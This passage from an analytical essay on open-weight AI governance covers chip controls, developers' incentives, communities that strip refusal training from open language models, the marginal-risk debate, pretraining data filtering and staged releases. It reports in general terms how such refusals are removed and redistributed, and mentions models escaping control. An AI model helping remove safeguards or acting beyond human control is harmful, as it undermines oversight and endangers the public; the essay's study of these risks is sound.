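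The November rule restricts Chinese companies, whether or not their models are dangerous, and does nothing to slow American ones. It shows that chips can be a chokepoint, but not that governments would use them to stop everybody. Government policy can also change quickly. The same government had loosened its controls on selling chips to China in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. A government may want both the chip sales and the restraint, whereas a card processor that drops a website rarely has a reason to want the site to succeed.

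*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for controlling hardware instead of model files. It compares weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, and chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which inspectors can find and count. It predicts that closing access to weights alone would move the problem to places that are harder to see. The deepfake cases support this prediction about files. But hardware controls would do little about a model whose weights were already public. The paper also calls for independent audits and expiry dates so that governments can't use control of chips for censorship.

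### Reasons to stop or carry on

People who make sexual deepfakes rarely appear in them. But a developer whose model helped start a pandemic or escaped control could be among the victims, as could the developer's family, which should make compliance more likely. Even members of MrDeepFakes objected to fraud partly because it might lead to new laws that affected them.

But the effect depends on what developers believe. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to fear it, and even someone who takes it seriously may go ahead, because they would get the rewards while other people would bear most of the risk. A founder who sees a one in ten chance of a fortune and a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe might take that gamble on everyone's behalf. A few people would want to cause harm, as those who make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) do, although they would probably need a model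 built by someone else.

Demand varies with the kind of danger. Few people want help with a biological weapon, so a developer could leave that knowledge out without annoying many users. Stability AI had a harder time with nudity, partly because its filter also spoiled ordinary pictures of people. Hacking skill is in greater demand, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Many businesses hope to buy models that can work for days without supervision, but that ability could also make a model hard to control. Asking them to give it up would resemble the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which ordinary users wanted back.

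Governments add to the demand for open models, whereas none wanted a leading national developer of face-swapping tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Mistral, a French developer that presents its open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI.

Open developers have less legal reason to hold back than LAION had, because publishing a powerful model is not a crime in the way that possessing CSAM is. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest general models, including open ones, to test them and report serious incidents. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone else modifies an open model to do harm.

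### How open language-model communities have responded

Developers usually train a language model to refuse certain requests before they publish its weights. These refusals limit users much as Stable Diffusion's filters did, and many users have removed them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports a search of Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and March 2026 that people had deliberately altered to remove the refusals. The search found 3,471, along with 8,164 repackaged copies that were easier to run on a home computer.

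The deepfake sites showed a similar pattern. Of the at least 1,055 accounts that had altered a model, 61% published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Most people who made copies had not altered any models themselves, and they seem to have copied whatever was public without coordinating with the makers. If Hugging Face removed an original, the copies would stay up under other names and on other sites.

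The work also became easier, which can raise *n* even if nobody changes their mind about the ethics. People published about 89 altered models a month in the 22 months before a programmer automated the work, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

Hosts have applied little pressure so far. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, which had flagged 16.5% of them. The flag marks a model as unsuitable for some audiences but leaves it online. This total isn't comparable with the other study's, because the two studies defined and searched for such models differently.

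Because a few accounts make many of the copies, hosts might be able to limit copying by acting against those accounts. One of the three busiest, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Nobody has reported whether other accounts replaced it, which would help show whether removing busy accounts works. 10a Labs found that new software using these models multiplied when the models became easy to install, several months before the surge in altered models. Making the models harder to find and install could therefore matter more than reducing their number, as it probably did with the archived Civitai models.

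These communities have not shown that they would build weapons. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 programs on GitHub that used an uncensored model as explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37%, and many users may just dislike being refused. Removing refusals also doesn't teach a model anything it had not already learned. The figures do show that hundreds of people will remove a safeguard that a developer added at the end of training, and that others only have to download the result.

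### The debate over open weights

The argument over whether to publish powerful models began before most of this evidence existed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) weighed the risks against the benefits and looked for other ways to achieve the aims of open source, such as giving outside researchers access to a model without releasing it to everyone.

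Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied in effect that critics should first measure the marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They examined seven common kinds of misuse and found the evidence of added risk weak for several, though they expected this to change as models improved.

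Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, is a sensible test for a single release but can mislead over many. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a long series of small increases can add up to a large one. If each release raised the risk by 2% over the last, every developer could say that its own model made little difference, yet the risk would double after 35 releases. The report recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk in advance and judging each increase against it.

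Supporters of openness have good arguments. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine its workings directly. People can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thought this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

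Both sides might accept an open model that lacked the dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could make one. The researchers used a list of keywords to remove the 8% of documents most likely to touch on weapons-relevant biology, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology.

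The filtered models did poorly on that test and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps of this training and 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within several hundred steps.

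O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand training steps is not much for anyone with the equipment, but they think good training material would be harder to get. The documents and test they borrowed cost over $200,000 to prepare, even though the contents were fairly harmless. By contrast, anyone who wanted to teach Stable Diffusion 2.0 about nudity could find millions of suitable pictures online. Few people could assemble accurate instructions for a weapon, so a filter against weapons knowledge might last longer than Stability AI's filter did.

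Filtering has other weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, and none of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The study also tested only small models. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to obey harmful requests, so it offers little protection against a model that acts beyond human control. As with Stable Diffusion 2.0, it also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally good unfiltered model.

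Some developers of open models have begun to set limits for themselves. Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, that sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. They must judge each model by what a well-funded stranger could turn it into, because its safeguards may not survive modification. The framework goes further than the face-swap project's rules, which never restricted the program itself. But it is voluntary, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in deciding that its models are not in the red zone.

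Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security companies tested it first, other customers then got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights last. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The staged release had given defenders some time to prepare, but Z.ai could no longer withdraw the weights.
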